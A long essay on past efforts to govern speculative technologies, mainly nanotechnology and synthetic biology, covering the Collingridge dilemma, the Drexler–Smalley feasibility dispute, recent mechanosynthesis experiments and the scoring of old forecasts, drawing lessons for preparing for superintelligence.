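# What past efforts to govern speculative technologies teach about preparing for superintelligence

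## How technologies came to be governed before they existed

Since the 1970s, scientists, research funders and governments have several times tried to manage dangers that nobody had yet observed, some of them from technologies that did not yet work. Molecular biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 while they argued over what the results might do outside the laboratory. In 2003 the US Congress required the federal nanotechnology programme to study its own effects on society, when the field's most famous proposed product, a machine that would assemble goods molecule by molecule, existed only on paper. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned against creating a kind of bacterium that no laboratory could yet create. These episodes are among the closest precedents for preparing for superintelligence.

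A technology is speculative if nobody has demonstrated its main claimed capability when people start to govern it. The label covers only that capability, and other parts of the same field may already exist. In nanotechnology, for example, companies were already selling nanoscale materials in the 2000s, while a factory that builds products molecule by molecule remained a proposal.

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's early definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A program that proved theorems better than any living mathematician would not qualify for that alone.

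### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why early governance is hard comes from *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know the harms are coming while they can still change the technology. This rarely happens because the effects are unknown early on, when the technology is easy to change, and by the time they are known, change has become slow and expensive.

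*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have altered the car's design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. The scientist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to car emissions only in the 1950s. By then there were millions of cars, and changing them meant changing many other things that had come to depend on them.

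Regulators eventually cleaned up much of the exhaust. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article on four decades of risk regulation, finds that controls on familiar kinds of pollution tend to come late and then catch up. The article counts this as success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible change happens in the meantime. Anyone who expects a technology's first serious failure to be irreversible cannot plan on catching up, which is the main argument for starting to govern it before it exists.

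Collingridge thought better prediction was a hopeless remedy and advised people to make decisions they could cheaply reverse. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that this involves keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones that lock everyone into specialised infrastructure. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much of it to buy without some forecast of the mistakes it is meant to correct. In 1908, for example, no one could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. The objection seems right, and it applies more strongly to a technology that does not exist yet, because there is no design to make flexible. Since forecasts vary in reliability, Croy's modest solution is for developers to keep at least some easily corrected options open and give forecasts more weight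 as they improve.

Knowledge and control also vary from case to case, which the simple statement of the dilemma leaves out. *Social Control of Technological Risks* identifies dangers that arise from research itself, before anyone deploys a product. Its examples are early gene splicing, experiments that make lethal influenza viruses easier to transmit, and particle colliders that a few physicists feared might destroy the Earth. Knowledge is poorest here, since experts disagree about whether the danger is even real, but control is unusually strong, because researchers depend on public money that comes with conditions and form a community small enough to argue the matter out. Early governance has mostly tried to use these two sources of control.

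The same article describes a less encouraging category, which includes nanotechnology, synthetic biology and AI. Each of these terms covers very different activities, so a rule that uses one of them to define its scope will probably restrict harmless work, miss dangerous work, or both.

### Anticipatory governance

The best-known attempt to act on the early side of the dilemma came from work on nanotechnology. David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, calls the approach anticipatory governance. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, describes it as building the capacity to foresee, discuss and adjust a technology "while such management is still possible". He distinguishes anticipation from prediction. Practitioners write several plausible futures and debate them with members of the public. They also place social scientists close to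 laboratory work so that findings about social effects can change it, a method called real-time technology assessment. The available measures lie between leaving a technology unrestricted and banning it, and include licences, liability rules, testing regimes, codes of conduct and treaties.

The approach drew criticism from the start. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) responds to three criticisms: that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that social scientists working so closely with laboratory researchers would become complicit in their overconfidence.

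### The two main cases

Nanotechnology went from a book to a federal programme in fourteen years:

- 1986: The American engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*. It proposed the molecular assembler, a machine that would build products by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision, and it raised the possibility that self-copying machines might consume the living world, the "grey goo" scenario.
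- January 2000: President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research programme spanning many federal agencies. Its first annual budget was $464 million, according to Roco (2023), in *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years*, whose author had proposed the programme at the White House the year before.
- December 2003: President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. It set up research on the technology's effects on society, and it required regular public input into decisions about nanoscale research.
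- 2005: Two federally funded Centers for Nanotechnology in Society began work, at Arizona State University and at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Guston gives their budgets as $6.2 million and $5 million over five years.

From early on, the programme funded something different from what people feared. The Initiative defined nanotechnology by size, as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, which covers a great deal of ordinary materials science. Meanwhile, Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley publicly disputed whether an assembler could work at all. By 2010 Guston conceded that most nanotechnology then on sale gave little hint of the revolutionary potential that had justified the investment. The nanotechnology that had reached the market consisted of engineered nanomaterials, which are manufactured materials with structures of roughly 1 to 100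 nanometres.

The social-science effort was small. The two centres together received about $2.2 million a year, while federal spending on nanotechnology research reached $1.7 billion in the 2010 fiscal year, according to *Settling into the midstream?* (Bosso, 2016). Research on health, safety and environmental risks received more, at $91.6 million, or about 5 percent of the total.

Synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts, genomes and cells, has a longer and less continuous history:

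- 1974 to 1976: Biologists called for a pause on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss safeguards, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year.
- The 2000s: Companies sold made-to-order DNA to a growing number of laboratories, and some of them began to check orders for sequences from dangerous organisms.
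- December 2024: Scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror bacteria, hypothetical bacteria built from molecules of the opposite handedness to those of all known life.

These episodes were speculative to different degrees. Gene splicing already worked in 1974, and only its hazards were hypothetical. DNA synthesis also worked when screening began, although the worst uses people had in mind were not yet feasible. Mirror bacteria are more speculative than either, because the organism itself does not exist.

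### Where AI stands in December 2026

Superintelligence is partly speculative, because it does not yet exist but capable precursors are in daily use. In September OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), people still set the research priorities, and more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the company's agents were finishing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, but failing 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Observers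 disagree about how far this is from superintelligence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with the length of task that AI handles reliably inside companies, and finds the extrapolations 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. The developers treat superintelligence as still to come. On November 30 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far it may surpass people, though according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not specify where the first limit should be. Four days later Jared Kaplan of the rival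 company Anthropic argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that AI must not improve itself without human oversight while alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, remains uncertain.

### Four questions for judging success

An early effort to govern a technology can produce reports, conferences and laws without affecting the technology at all. Four questions separate the efforts that mattered from the rest:

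1. Did the effort change what researchers did?
2. Did it do so before the capability existed?
3. Would the change have happened anyway?
4. Did the change hold once the capability arrived?

An effort changed what researchers did if, because of it, somebody ran a different experiment, dropped a line of work or added a safeguard. The 2003 Act meets this test only if it changed work in laboratories, regardless of its wording. Timing separates anticipation from ordinary regulation. Rules on car exhaust, for example, changed cars a great deal but came decades after them.

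It matters whether a change holds because early restraint can be very easy. People give up little by promising not to build something that nobody can build yet. Once it can be built, money, careers and rivals make the promise harder to keep, and the technology becomes harder to control, as described in the late side of Collingridge's dilemma. We don't yet know whether a change will hold for mirror bacteria or superintelligence.

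The hardest questions to answer are whether the change would have happened anyway and whether it prevented any harm. When no harm occurs, the change may have prevented it, the harm may never have been possible, or people may have been lucky. *Social Control of Technological Risks* encounters this problem with gene splicing and the particle colliders. Experts assessed the danger, the research went ahead, and nothing terrible followed. The article accepts that this may have been responsible management, but also that the assessments may have been closer to a ritual performed before a gamble that turned out well.

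When a disaster was unlikely to begin with, its absence is weak evidence that a safeguard worked. Suppose a hazard had a one in twenty chance of causing a disaster if nobody acted. A perfect safeguard would guarantee no disaster, but even with a worthless one there would be no disaster 95 percent of the time. Seeing no disaster therefore raises the odds that the safeguard was perfect rather than worthless by only about 5 percent. If the chance of disaster had been nine in ten, seeing none would have multiplied those odds by ten. Speculative technologies usually resemble the one-in-twenty case, or worse, because nobody knows what the initial chance was.

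The historical record is also skewed, because abandoned projects leave few traces and later observers readily assume that they could never have worked. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists dozens of technologies that states delayed or gave up, including most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments considered or began. Some projects did end because of cost or doubts about feasibility, but others ended because of bureaucratic infighting or a treaty, and a few because of real concern about the risk. Historians who miss this will undercount successful restraint. People who ran a governance effort are at least as tempted to overcount it, since they can take credit for any disaster that did not occur.

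Engineers in civil aviation and nuclear power can partly judge whether their safeguards work by studying many small failures. A technology that does not exist has no near misses to study. Better evidence of whether an effort to govern it made a difference comes from what researchers were planning before the effort began, letters and minutes that record why they changed course, and what comparable laboratories did beyond the effort's reach. If laboratories that had never heard of a pause dropped the same experiments at the same time, the pause probably did little. Such comparisons can show that an effort changed behaviour, but not that the abandoned work was dangerous, which depends on whether the feared technology could have worked at all.

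## Judging whether the technology is possible

When the US government began to fund nanotechnology, nobody knew whether a molecular assembler could work. Time spent on grey goo was wasted if an assembler was impossible, but otherwise the federal programme was ignoring the most consequential thing its field might produce. Scientists and officials tried several times between 2001 and 2015 to settle the question, but failed. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have settled part of it.

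### What Drexler proposed

In ordinary chemistry, molecules mixed in a liquid or gas react through chance collisions, and the chemist picks ingredients and conditions that favour the wanted reaction. Drexler proposed a machine that would instead hold a reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen spot on a workpiece and press it there until a bond formed, a process now known as mechanosynthesis. Repeating this with different molecules at different spots could in principle build structures that no mixture would produce.

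Drexler's 1986 design, quoted at length in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), resembles a factory smaller than a living cell. The whole assembler contains about a million atoms, and its stubby arm, mounted on a box, is a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device reads instructions encoded as bumps on a molecular tape, then moves the arm and changes the tool at its tip accordingly. Conveyors bring in fuel and groups of atoms. Drexler assumed that the arm could place a million atoms a second because fast enzymes process molecules at about that rate.

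At a million atoms a second, a single arm would need about 1.6 trillion years to build a kilogram of carbon. Positional assembly therefore needs enormous numbers of arms to make anything visible, and in 1986 Drexler proposed that assemblers build more assemblers. He estimated that a self-copying machine, including extra arms, a tape reader and a small computer, would contain under 150 million atoms, then allowed a billion to be safe. At the same speed, a machine of a billion atoms would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, and the population would double each time. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 68 billion machines. If they were made of carbon, they would together weigh only about a milligram, but eight more hours of doubling would bring them to roughly a ton.

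Both the hope and the fear came from this arithmetic. Replicators that could position atoms and copy themselves could make almost any product in large quantities, for little more than the price of common chemicals. Drexler's replicator floated in a bottle of prepared ingredients. A replicator that could find its own materials and energy in the open would keep doubling by consuming living things, a scenario known as grey goo.

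Drexler later dropped the free-floating replicator. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that manufacturing does not need self-copying machines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler explained to a general audience that a fixed factory with nanoscale parts is simpler and more efficient, so nobody has a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would take. He compared the factory to a desktop printer. He called grey goo an "obsolete distraction", but granted that no physical law forbids it.

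Even after the revision, Drexler still expected a nanofactory to be able to make another nanofactory. In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), he had estimated that such production systems could double in under 10,000 seconds, according to *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), an investigation by the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Growth would still be exponential, but the machines would stay where people put them and would need somebody to supply chemicals and design files. The main danger therefore shifted from an accident to what people might choose to make. Anyone judging feasibility also had to assess a different design, since arguments against roaming nanobots no longer applied to the one Drexler was defending.

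### Smalley's objections and Drexler's replies

Richard Smalley won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. He credited Drexler's 1986 book with starting his interest in nanotechnology, but he became Drexler's most prominent critic. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001, he asked how soon Drexler's nanometre-scale robots would arrive and wrote, "The simple answer is never."

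Smalley argued that a machine that inserts one atom must also control its neighbours, because the electrons that hold an atom in place respond to every other atom nearby. He supposed that each of these atoms would need a separate manipulator arm. The arms are also made of atoms, so they cannot all fit in the space where the reaction happens, which is about one nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem is that the atom being moved also bonds to the arm that carries it, so the arm will often be unable to release it in the right place.

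Drexler replied in an open letter, and Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced the four-letter exchange that followed. Drexler wrote that his machines position whole reactive molecules and have no fingers. The atoms in a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, and these bonds hold them in place, which Smalley had thought would require extra arms. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build a cell's proteins, also do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley had some reason for his reading, because the 1986 book described an arm that adds material "atom by atom (or group by group)". Drexler has since called the phrase "atom by atom" a technically inaccurate popularisation.

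Smalley then changed his argument. He accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes work only in water and so cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most other materials used in modern technology. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes and would work dry. He said conveyors would bring the reactants together, and because molecules would meet only where the machine put them, most unwanted reactions would never start. He expected a million or more operations a second, as reliable as the switching in a digital computer. In his last letter, Smalley conceded that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He thought very few reactions would work reliably.

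By the end, the two men agreed that a machine with a finger for every atom cannot work, and that some kinds of molecular machine can do precise chemistry, because cells contain such machines. They still disagreed about whether this chemistry can work without a liquid, and about how many reactions would be reliable enough to use.

Neither side won the argument about liquid at the time. According to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote in June 2004 that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that water is essential. He was a party to the dispute and had co-founded the institute. An essay in The New Atlantis from about the same time went further, saying that nobody had sustained a scientific case against his version of nanotechnology. Even if that was right, it showed only that the design had survived criticism on paper. Only laboratory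 experiments can show how many reactions work reliably.

### Two official reviews

Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering dismissed the idea in a long joint report in 2004. They had found nothing in refereed journals to suggest that such machines could exist, and mainstream science and industry showed no interest in developing them. Open Philanthropy later checked the basis for this conclusion and found that only two pages of the report dealt with the subject. Those pages cited the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, and they seemed to address the 1986 assembler more than the later factory. The report is weak evidence about feasibility. Peer-reviewed experiments seldom appear on a subject that no mainstream group is working on, so the lack of interest may explain why the two academies found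 nothing in the journals.

The American review was more careful, although Congress had asked an odd question. In the 2003 Act, it ordered a one-time study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for manufacturing at the molecular scale. In self-assembly, molecules drift together at random and settle into a pattern, as DNA strands do, whereas Drexler's machines would put each piece in place. A National Research Council committee covered both in the National Academy of Sciences' *A Matter of Size* (2006), which has four pages on Drexler's kind of manufacturing.

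The committee reasoned that such machinery would need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost no wasted energy to make large objects. It identified no specific mistake in Drexler's calculations and accepted that they used established science. But it said that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speeds or efficiencies of real systems, because most of the underlying steps had never been demonstrated. A computer model can show that a finished structure would be stable without showing how to build it. The committee therefore recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory.

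For comparison, the committee cited Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket and current studies of space elevators. A rocket put a satellite in orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. In 1903, a sceptic and an enthusiast could both have accepted his equations and still disagreed about whether anyone would ever fly to space.

In an interview summarised by Beckstead (2014) in *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014*, Drexler said that leaders of the nanotechnology community in Washington had pressed first to prevent the study and then for a negative finding, and that the call for research funding disappeared from the executive summary. Drexler is an interested party, and his supporters were much happier with the review in 2006. On the Foresight Institute's website, Christine, in *National Academies nanotechnology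 report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, judged it "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC". She also guessed that a committee member who sat on the institute's board had played a big part in it. The short version of the findings that she quoted describes experiments as "appropriate" but does not mention funding. This fits Drexler's claim about the funding call, but it is not evidence for or against the alleged pressure.

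### The 2015 investigation

Nine years later, Open Philanthropy was considering whether to fund work on the risks of atomically precise manufacturing, the later name for Drexler's proposal. Its researcher, Nick Beckstead, interviewed five people for what Open Philanthropy described as a shallow inquiry, and he did not try to judge the technical arguments himself. Two of the five, Drexler and Phoenix, were leading proponents, and Beckstead disclosed that he had once worked with Drexler at Oxford.

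The interviewees generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle, but they disagreed about which materials it could handle and how to develop it. Drexler wanted to start with soft biological materials such as folded DNA and use them to build harder machinery. The physicist Richard Jones also preferred to start with soft materials, but saw no clear way to get from soft machines to hard ones. Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist whose work involved moving atoms with microscopes, preferred to start with hard surfaces. Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof that the technology was possible or impossible, and none of the five interviewees considered the 2003 letters conclusive.

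Moriarty's view is the most useful of these in hindsight because he said what was missing. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), he thought the approach was probably feasible for a fairly narrow set of materials. He considered silicon more promising than diamond because large, flat, nearly perfect silicon surfaces are easier to prepare. Nobody had yet built a three-dimensional object while controlling the path of every atom. To do so, researchers would have to know and control the chemistry at the very end of the microscope's tip. They would also have to build larger objects, work faster, correct errors and see what they were making.

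### What experiments had shown by 2026

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has since solved much of the tip problem by reversing the roles of the microscope's tip and sample. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a flat sample, and researchers often have little control over how the tip's last few atoms are arranged. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method in which tall molecules standing on a surface act as the tip, and the building takes place on a flat silicon chip above them. Chemists make these molecules to a known design, so the researchers know what the working end consists of. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, long-standing advocates of Drexler's programme, are among the company's authors.

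Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the method to put carbon where they wanted it. Each tool molecule stands on three legs and carries a pair of carbon atoms on a germanium atom, with an iodine atom as a protective cap. The procedure, in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, runs as follows:

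1. Voltage pulses knock two hydrogen atoms off the hydrogen-coated chip, leaving two reactive silicon sites.
2. A higher voltage strips the iodine cap from the tool, away from the building site.
3. The researchers line up the tool with the two sites and set the voltage to zero, so that only mechanical motion drives the reaction.
4. They bring the surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, pulling back to take an image after each step, until a bond forms between carbon and silicon.
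5. As the tool pulls away, its bond to the germanium breaks and the carbon pair stays on the chip.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. The team placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, and added second pairs on top of earlier ones to make four-carbon chains. For a pattern of two such chains side by side, the four successive steps succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent of the time. Multiplying those rates gives about a 70 percent chance of finishing the eight-atom pattern without a mistake.

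The company's other experiment that spring showed that atoms do stick to the tool, as Smalley said in his "sticky fingers" objection, but that a chemist can choose how strongly. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) pressed the same kind of tool against bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The bonds on either side of the carbon pair were almost equally strong, so it was hard to predict which would break. The team then made a tool with shorter legs and with carbon in place of the germanium, which strengthened the bond on the tool's side. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, including 100 at a much less extreme temperature, 77 degrees above absolute zero.

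These results refute Smalley's claim that controlled chemistry needs a liquid, at least for this handful of reactions, but the procedure is far from a working factory. At 93 percent per step, only about one attempt in a thousand would get through 100 steps without an error. To build something the size of Drexler's million-atom assembler two atoms at a time, with even odds of making no mistake, the failure rate would have to fall from nearly 7 percent to about one in 700,000. Good error correction would relax that requirement. Blue and colleagues removed some stray atoms afterwards, which they call a preliminary form of error correction, but their longest structures took about ten removals. The procedure also stops for an image after every tiny movement, so it is far slower than a million operations a second.

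### A procedure for judging feasibility

Much of the argument went wrong because people treated three questions as one: whether the technology is physically possible, whether there is a path to it from present tools, and when it might arrive. It helps to ask these separately. A machine may be physically possible even though nobody knows how to build it, and engineers may know how to build a machine but be unable to say when it will be ready.

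Smalley wrote that Drexler's failure to offer a working strategy amounted to an admission that the idea could not work. This confused whether the technology is physically possible with whether there is a path to building it. The lack of a strategy is some evidence about the path but very little about the physics. Drexler made the opposite mistake when he argued from sound physical principles that failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament. That conclusion follows only if there is a path that a rival could take fairly soon. The 2006 committee did better than either because it did not dispute the physics and said that the path was unknown.

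The next step is to name an experiment whose result the two sides predict differently. One experiment available in 2003 was to press a reactive molecule against a surface in a vacuum a few hundred times and count how often the intended bond formed. Smalley expected it to fail most of the time, while Drexler expected it to be as reliable as a computer. In 2026, one well-prepared reaction succeeded 93 percent of the time, far above Smalley's prediction and far below Drexler's. A run of thousands of placements in which the machine finds and repairs its own errors would now change the verdict on manufacturing. A tool built by positional assembly and then used to build something else would be even stronger evidence.

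It also matters whether anyone is paid to run the experiment, because a missing result means little if nobody has looked for it. The federal programme excluded Drexler's proposal from its funding, and in 2015 Open Philanthropy found no focused effort to develop it anywhere, even though the programme was spending more than $1.5 billion a year. Jones guessed that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field, which is about 1 percent of what the programme would spend in that time at its 2015 rate. Jones attributed the slow progress mainly to the difficulty of the science, while Drexler blamed misconceptions and lack of coordination. Without a funded attempt, nobody could tell which of them was right. The one company's results don't settle the question either, because better instruments may have helped it as much as its focus did.

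### Applying the procedure to superintelligence

There is a strong case that superintelligence is physically possible. Human brains show that matter can do general intellectual work, much as ribosomes show that molecular machines can do precise chemistry. Neither example proves that engineers can build something far better than nature did. But a brain has to fit in a skull, run on about 20 watts, and learn from one lifetime of experience. A computer has none of these limits, and it would be surprising if the best human performance were the most that physics allows.

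The results of 2026 bear on whether there is a workable path to superintelligence. The route AI companies discuss most is automating AI research, so that each generation of systems helps build a better one. Like self-copying in Drexler's argument for nanotechnology, this would turn a modest ability into a very large one. Part of the route already exists. OpenAI's research agents are a working demonstration of a kind that nanotechnology lacked in 2003, so automated research is no longer pure speculation.

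Errors compound here as they do with atoms. The agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, and the agents could neither check their work nor try again, they would finish about 2 percent of such projects. In practice they can do both, so the most useful thing to measure is how often they catch their own mistakes before a person has to. On longer tasks, most of their successes still need a person to step in.

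The results leave three things unproven. People still set the research priorities at OpenAI, so the results do not show that AI can choose which problems are worth working on. They also do not show that the loop sustains itself, since a system could speed up research a great deal while each further improvement became harder to find. Finally, success at AI research, where an experiment soon shows whether an idea worked, may not carry over to tasks with slow or ambiguous feedback, such as running an institution or negotiating a treaty. Superintelligence as defined earlier would also have to do those tasks better than the best people.

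An experiment relevant to the first two would let an AI system choose a research direction, do the work and train a successor without human help, then let the successor do the same. If the gains held steady or grew over several rounds, the case that a path exists would be very strong. If they shrank each time despite ample computing power, that would be evidence against this route, though not against others.

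Work on automated AI researchers is well funded, unlike mechanosynthesis in 2015, and OpenAI is openly trying to build one. A long run of failures would therefore be some evidence that it can't be done. But the companies best able to test this also profit from a favourable result, and outside evaluators such as METR report that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

Running the full experiment is also dangerous, unlike placing carbon atoms on a cold chip. Success would produce the capability that people are trying to prepare for, without the human oversight that Kaplan called for. Assessors will have to use partial versions, such as letting agents improve small models over several rounds while people approve each successor before it starts work.

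## Checking old forecasts against what happened

Even when a technology is possible, anyone preparing for it has to guess when it will arrive and what it will do. Advocates, officials and critics made many such forecasts about nanotechnology and synthetic biology, and enough of the deadlines have passed to check how accurate the forecasts were.

### How to score a forecast

Most old forecasts are too vague to mark as simply right or wrong. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a group that includes the forecasting researchers Philip Tetlock and Ezra Karger similarly complains that bold claims about AI rarely lead to forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. To score a forecast fairly, it helps to write down the exact claim, its deadline, what the forecaster stood to gain, and what observation would make the claim true or false, all before looking at the outcome.

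A 1992 US Senate hearing shows why a forecast's exact wording matters. Senator Al Gore asked Drexler what to expect by 2010 if molecular nanotechnology got the kind of support biotechnology had received over the previous ten years. Drexler replied that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast a research programme would progress. He then said that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major applications. The forecast is false if it is shortened to "assemblers by 2007". But his actual answer can't be scored, because it depended on funding that never came and "would not be surprising" could mean almost any probability.

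A forecaster's interests suggest which way a forecast might be wrong, though they don't make it wrong. An official defending a research budget, for example, gains from a forecast of a large market, while a campaigner gains from a frightening forecast.

One outcome can't prove a probability forecast right or wrong, but a scorer can still measure how far off the forecast was. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, someone who gave it 60 percent scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, and someone who gave it 7 percent scores 0.86. A person who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

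Even a precise claim with a deadline can be impossible to settle. In the early 2000s the astronomer Martin Rees offered a public bet that by the end of 2020 bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later took it. The outcome depends on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which scientists still dispute.

Capability, timing, harm, market size and public reaction need separate scores, because a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

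### Nanotechnology

| Forecast | Who stood to gain | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular assemblers | Advocates seeking research support | "A few decades" from 1986; molecular-sized devices around 2015 | Laboratory placement of a few atoms at a time; no assembler | False for 2015; the looser deadline is running out |
| A $1 trillion market | Officials, consultants, companies raising money | 2015 | Passed in 2013 on a broad definition, missed on a narrow one | Depends on the definition |
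| Four generations of products | Officials running the federal programme | 2001, 2005, 2010 and 2015 | The first two on sale; the later ones largely prototypes | Partly true |
| Asbestos-like harm from some carbon nanotubes | Toxicologists and campaigners, slightly | None | Confirmed in rodents for some long, stiff types; no known human cancers | True of the hazard; open for people |
| A public revolt like the one over GM food | Social scientists and others who worked on public engagement | None, but people expected it in the 2000s | A few protests and widespread indifference | False |

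The predicted arrival of assemblers kept moving back. MIT Technology Review summarized Drexler's books of 1986 and 1992 as predicting them in "a few decades". In 2003, seventeen years after the first book, a briefing for a U.S. House of Representatives hearing gave nearly the same timeline. It described Christine Peterson, who had co-founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, as someone who could explain the "Next Industrial Revolution" that would arrive in the next few decades.

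Drexler once made a forecast precise enough to check. He wrote in a 1993 issue of *Wired* that trends in miniaturisation pointed to devices of molecular size around 2015, which could let a million supercomputers of the time fit in a pocket. The prediction is recorded in a database at Elon University. The fastest supercomputer of 1993 did about 60 billion calculations a second, so a million of them would have outrun the fastest machine of 2015, which filled a large hall. A 2015 phone matched a few of them at most. Transistors had kept shrinking, but their smallest parts were still dozens of atoms wide.

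Other promises came true by a different route. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* reports that in January 2000 Clinton promised devices that would translate foreign languages as fast as people talk, and molecular computers the size of a teardrop with the power of the fastest supercomputers of the day. Phones now translate speech almost as fast as people talk, using machine learning on ordinary silicon chips, but nobody sells a molecular computer. The same essay points out that nanoscale research succeeded in areas that got little attention, such as the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells, and quantum dots, the tiny crystals that improve colour in some television screens.

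The federal programme's own forecasts were more cautious. The National Academy of Sciences' 2006 review recorded Roco's prediction of four overlapping generations of products. Passive nanostructures, such as coatings containing nanoparticles, had begun to appear in 2001, and active ones, such as transistors and targeted drugs, in about 2005. The last two generations were still to come. Roco expected three-dimensional systems of nanoscale parts around 2010, and systems in which every molecule has its own structure and role around 2015.

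By 2023 Roco counted all four generations as having arrived before 2020, on a chart that labels them "at prototype stage". Prototypes certainly existed, and three chemists shared the 2016 Nobel Prize for designing molecular machines. But the 2006 version referred to products, and a fourth-generation product would have been hard to find in 2015.

The most accurate forecast of harm was also one of the narrowest. Some carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms, are like asbestos fibres in being long, thin, stiff and hard for the body to break down. From the late 1990s, scientists warned that these nanotubes might damage the lungs and their lining as asbestos does. In 2008 a team led from Edinburgh injected several kinds into the abdomens of mice, where the lining resembles the one around the lungs. Long, straight nanotubes caused inflammation and scar-like lesions similar to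 those from long asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed one stiff type as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify the others.

Nobody has yet linked a human cancer to nanotubes. That is only mildly reassuring, because asbestos cancers usually take decades to appear and few people worked with nanotubes before the 2000s.

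*Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies* (Nerlich, 2018) concludes that the public outcry over nanotechnology that many officials and social scientists feared in the 2000s never came. They had worried about the kind of opposition that drove genetically modified food out of many European supermarkets, and this fear shaped policy for years. The paper finds no real public debate about synthetic biology either. Most people paid no attention to nanotechnology, although protesters disrupted official debates on it in France in 2009 and 2010, and a parcel bomb from a Mexican extremist group injured two academics in 2011.

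Nerlich leaves open whether the public engagement work of those years helped keep people calm. It probably did little, since it could hardly have calmed those who had never heard of it or of nanotechnology. Nanotechnology may also have lacked an obvious product for people to refuse. Anyone who disliked genetically modified food could avoid buying it, but few shoppers knew which goods contained nanomaterials.

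### The trillion-dollar market

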